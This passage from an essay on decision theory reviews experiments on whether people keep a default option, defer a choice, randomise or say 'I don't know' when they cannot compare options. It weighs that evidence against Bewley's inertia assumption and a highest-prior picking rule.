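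Someone who just picks has another defence if she has imprecise probabilities for her own future picks, so that no single strategy or coin toss represents what she will do. Pettigrew and colleagues find that a natural extension of E-admissibility still excludes this, because each function ranks its own best strategy higher, but that maximality need not, because different functions rank different strategies higher. They find it hard to see how anyone could pick in this imprecise way, except perhaps by tossing a coin of unknown bias. An agent that follows the highest-prior rule with a fixed prior can't use this defence, because it knows exactly what it will pick from each menu.

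An agent that decides to coordinate must in effect select one function from its credal set and use it for every choice. Pettigrew compares this with permissivism about precise beliefs, the view that the evidence often allows a rational person to adopt any of several exact probabilities. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that the coordinating agent acts as if it had an exact probability but can still regard the default and the gamble as incomparable. A permissivist who had settled on 0.55 for X would instead prefer the default on the first menu and the gamble on the second.

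## Experiments on whether people keep the default when they cannot compare

Bewley assumed that people who cannot compare two options keep the one they have. Experiments since the 1980s have found that people often keep what they have, but they might do so for other reasons. A test of Bewley's assumption has to measure both whether a person can compare the options and whether she keeps the default, and most experiments measure only one.

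### Status-quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard. The students had 20 to 25 minutes and received no payment. In one question, they imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the money came with no investments attached. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four, and the student decided whether to leave it there. Each student saw only one version of each question, so the experiment compares different groups of students.

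Most options did best as the status quo. In the four-option version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds when no option was the status quo, 47% when the money was already in bonds, and 21% when it was in something else. Across six questions with two, three or four options, the results roughly fit two equations:

Share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

Share when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

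So if two options would split a neutral group evenly, about 59% choose whichever is the status quo. These equations would fit a group in which 17% kept whatever they had and the rest chose as they would have anyway, though other mixtures of people could produce the same totals. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two pre-registered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants, that repeated four of the questions and found strong support for the bias in three.

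These results don't show why people kept the status quo. A student might have kept the investment she had because she couldn't compare it with the other, thought the two equally good, feared regretting a change, or didn't want to think hard about an imaginary inheritance. She might also have taken her great-uncle's choice as advice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the status quo first but varied the order in the neutral version, so some of the effect may come from the order of the options.

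Another of their questions resembles the small-improvement test. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move to another building, with the new landlord paying the moving expenses. One group of 58 started in an older building and named the largest rent increase they would accept to move to a newer, more convenient one. Another group of 75 started in the newer building and named the rent cut they would need to move to the older one. The average increase was 10.1% and the average cut was 22.4%, measured against the same base. A person with both limits would stay in whichever building she occupied if the difference in rent fell between them. Indifference is a poor explanation for this, because someone who was indifferent at one rent would move for a slightly better one. But people may also value a building more once they occupy it, which would produce the same range even if they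 could compare the two buildings.

### Paying to postpone a choice

Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences directly if the experimenter assumes that preferences are complete. Without that assumption, the experimenter has to let people do something other than choose and then work out what someone who was merely indifferent would have done.

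In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount of money. According to Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, a person could commit immediately to either option, with a small bonus added to its prizes, or wait a week and choose between the two without the bonus. Someone indifferent between the original options should commit, because either option with the bonus is better than both originals. Someone with a preferential gap may give up the bonus and wait. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But a person with complete preferences might also give up the bonus if she thought her need for cash could change during the week.

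Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested postponement with real goods at the University of St Andrews. In two experiments, students saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets that could be drawn from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each student and asked for a final choice from it. One student in four won the headset they had finally chosen, plus £7 or £8 minus any charges. Deferring cost a winner £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

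After exclusions, the two experiments had 282 participants, of whom 154 could defer. About 35% of those 154 deferred at least once, and those who did deferred on nearly half of their menus. The average across all 154 was about one menu in six.

Some students deferred even when they had nothing to compare. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, where deferring cost money and left the student with the same headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 students who deferred on at least one of these menus, leaving 86 in that group. They report that including the 58 doesn't weaken the main results, but so many exclusions cast doubt on deferral as a measure of incomparability.

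Other evidence supports their interpretation. Students deferred at about the same rate in the first experiment, where they could try on the headsets before their final choice, as in the second, where they received no new information. Larger menus didn't lead to more deferral, so having too many options was probably not the cause. Students who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. A model in which a person defers unless one headset is better than all the others fitted the choices of more than 80% of them better than a model with complete preferences did.

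Deferring is different from keeping a default, because these students had no headset to keep and would have to choose one eventually. An agent that picks from its permissible set could have picked immediately and saved the fee. The students who deferred paid to decide later without the larger charge for changing their minds. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't properly test models in which people choose any undominated option, as maximality permits.

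### Leaving the choice to chance

In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), participants could choose between two options or let a random device choose for them. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, each menu contained a lottery with known odds and a gamble with unknown odds, both with the same two prizes, and only the lottery's odds changed between menus. Someone who was merely indifferent at one set of odds should prefer the lottery when its odds improved and the gamble when they got worse, so she would let the device choose at most once.

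About half of the participants used the randomising device more than once. They might have been unable to compare the options, liked randomising for its own sake, or wanted to reduce their uncertainty. Cettolin and Riedl therefore ran another experiment that charged a small amount for using the device. Of those who used it more than once, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Those who always paid apparently preferred randomising, while the behaviour of those who used the device only when it was free was consistent with Bewley's model of incomplete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl also report that mistakes and a distorted view of probabilities don't explain the pattern.

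This supports Bewley's account of preferences, but it doesn't test his inertia assumption. The participants held neither option when they chose, so they had no status quo to keep. Picking the lottery every time would have been equally consistent with incomplete preferences.

### Saying "I don't know"

A simpler way to find gaps is to ask people, but they need a reason to answer carefully. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 people online for their main experiment. Participants ranked pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know. Either before or after this, they also faced the same pairs without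 the last two answers, so they had to rank one gamble higher.

Nielsen and Rigotti paid each participant $5 and gave her a 10% chance of a bonus. If the bonus depended on her unforced answers, they used those answers to estimate her preferences and paid her the gamble they predicted she would choose from a new pair. When she answered "I don't know" about a pair, they left that pair out of the estimate, so she had a reason to give that answer when a guess might make the estimate less accurate. Participants knew little about how the estimation worked, so the procedure depends partly on their trust in it.

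In this experiment, 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so for only about 7% of their pairs, or about 3% of pairs across all participants. Participants seemed to distinguish this answer from indifference. When the two gambles in a pair were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. When the gambles differed, the pairs that people couldn't rank had payoffs further apart than the pairs they ranked the same. The answers also largely fitted the theory. If a participant couldn't rank gamble A against gamble B, she shouldn't prefer B to a third gamble that pays more than A whatever happens. When participants had a strict preference in such cases, they preferred the third gamble 87% of the time.

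Participants reported indifference in about 4.5% of pairs, more often than they said they didn't know. This fits poorly with this interpretation, because exact indifference should be rarer than a gap. Some participants may have described gaps as ties. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) makes false claims of indifference risky. Someone who chooses every item on a menu receives one at random, so anyone who prefers some of the items to others may end up with a worse one.

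Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for gaps that people didn't report. Participants who had expressed a strict preference between two gambles reversed it 14% of the time when they faced the same pair in the forced version, and 95% of participants did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these participants had gaps they were unaware of. But the 95% figure is weak evidence, because occasional carelessness would produce much the same result. Someone with a 5% chance of reversing by mistake on each of 45 pairs has about a 90% chance of at least one reversal. Reversals were most common for the pairs that other participants had said they couldn't rank, which is better evidence of unnoticed gaps.

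### Whether unclear odds cause the gaps

In Bewley's theory, gaps come from imprecise beliefs, but Nielsen and Rigotti found that beliefs mattered little. At the end of the experiment, 47% of participants were uncertain about their own estimate of the chance of a verb. Of these, 43% had answered "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were certain. They then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people who knew that the chance was exactly one third or one half, and 37% of them answered "I don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps came from people's uncertainty about how much risk they wanted to take.

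Danan and Ziegelmeyer's results suggest the same, since they found incomplete preferences over lotteries, whose odds people know. Cettolin and Riedl, however, found patterns that fit Bewley's model of unclear beliefs. The results may well differ because participants faced different kinds of choices. Both of Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles depended on the same word, so a participant's uncertainty about that word affected both. Cettolin and Riedl's participants compared a lottery with known odds to a gamble with unknown odds, and the missing information was the main difference between the two.

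*Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?* (Sautua, 2017) comes closest to testing Bewley's assumption directly. Participants chose between two simple gambles for real money, one of which was the status quo. Sautua varied the conditions across groups to separate inertia caused by the wish to avoid regretting a change from inertia caused by indecisiveness under ambiguity, where people couldn't compare the gambles because the odds were unclear. Sautua found the two causes equally important. This is evidence that Bewley's explanation is partly right, but it also means that an observer can't infer a preferential gap just from seeing someone keep the status quo.

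### How often people used each alternative

The experiments gave people different ways to avoid making an active choice, so their rates are not measurements of the same thing.

| Experiment | Alternative to an active choice | How often people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Samuelson and Zeckhauser | Keep the status quo | About 59%, where a neutral group would split evenly |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Defer for a fee | 35% of people at least once, about one menu in six |
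| Cettolin and Riedl | Let a random device choose | About half of people more than once |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Answer "I don't know" | 39% of people at least once, about 3% of pairs |

Similar shares of people deferred and answered "I don't know", but people deferred far more often per decision. Headsets differ in brand, sound and convenience, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles differed only in two sums of money. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs or wrote them as complicated formulas for 200 further participants, 76% answered "I don't know" at least once, and about half did so for each of the two most complicated pairs. Much of the variation therefore seems to depend on how hard the options are to compare. A default could often determine which job someone chooses, though it would rarely determine a choice between simple gambles.

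People were also more consistent when they could avoid choosing. In the headset experiments, 71% of students who could defer never contradicted themselves in the choices they did make, compared with 57% of students who had to choose every time. The difference came mainly from the most indecisive third of students, of whom 78% were consistent if they could defer and 47% if they couldn't. For the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. Nielsen and Rigotti similarly found many more intransitive choices when participants had to choose, and could attribute about a third of those choices to pairs that people had called equal or couldn't rank.

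### Whether people follow a prior over actions

None of these experiments tests the highest-prior rule separately from the status-quo rule. Neither Costa-Gomes and colleagues nor Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a default, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser's default was always the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's neutral groups do show which options are most popular, and popularity is one possible source of a prior. In a question about dividing a budget, 39% of the neutral group chose a 30–70 split and 18% chose 70–30, but 52% chose 70–30 when it was the existing division. So the status quo can draw many people away from the most popular option. But the neutral group had already evaluated the options, and there is no evidence that the people who kept the 70–30 split were unable to compare it with the others.

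If people settled difficult comparisons by a fixed ranking, they would make the same choice whenever they faced the same pair. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that many experiments find that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again. These changes could come from mistakes or shifting tastes, but they fit arbitrary picking, or sampling from a prior, better than always taking the action with the highest prior.

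Samuelson and Zeckhauser also describe a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years. One day in 1968 he ordered chicken salad, and he has ordered it ever since. If his default had been the lunch he had eaten most often, he would have gone back to ham and cheese the next day. His default seems to have been the status quo, meaning his most recent choice, though he may just have discovered that he preferred chicken salad.

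An experiment could separate the two rules by recording what people usually choose, giving them something else, and then offering to exchange it for their usual choice. It would first have to establish which pairs of options they can't compare, perhaps with Nielsen and Rigotti's questions. On those pairs, the status-quo rule predicts that people will keep what they were just given, even if the experimenter adds a small bonus for exchanging it. The highest-prior rule, with the prior based on habit, predicts that they will return to their usual choice.

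Even if an experiment clearly showed that people keep the default at a high rate, it wouldn't show that they ought to. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students didn't seem to regard the status quo as much of a reason to choose an option. Many hadn't noticed that the wording of the questions made one option the status quo, and those who had noticed said it shouldn't make much difference.
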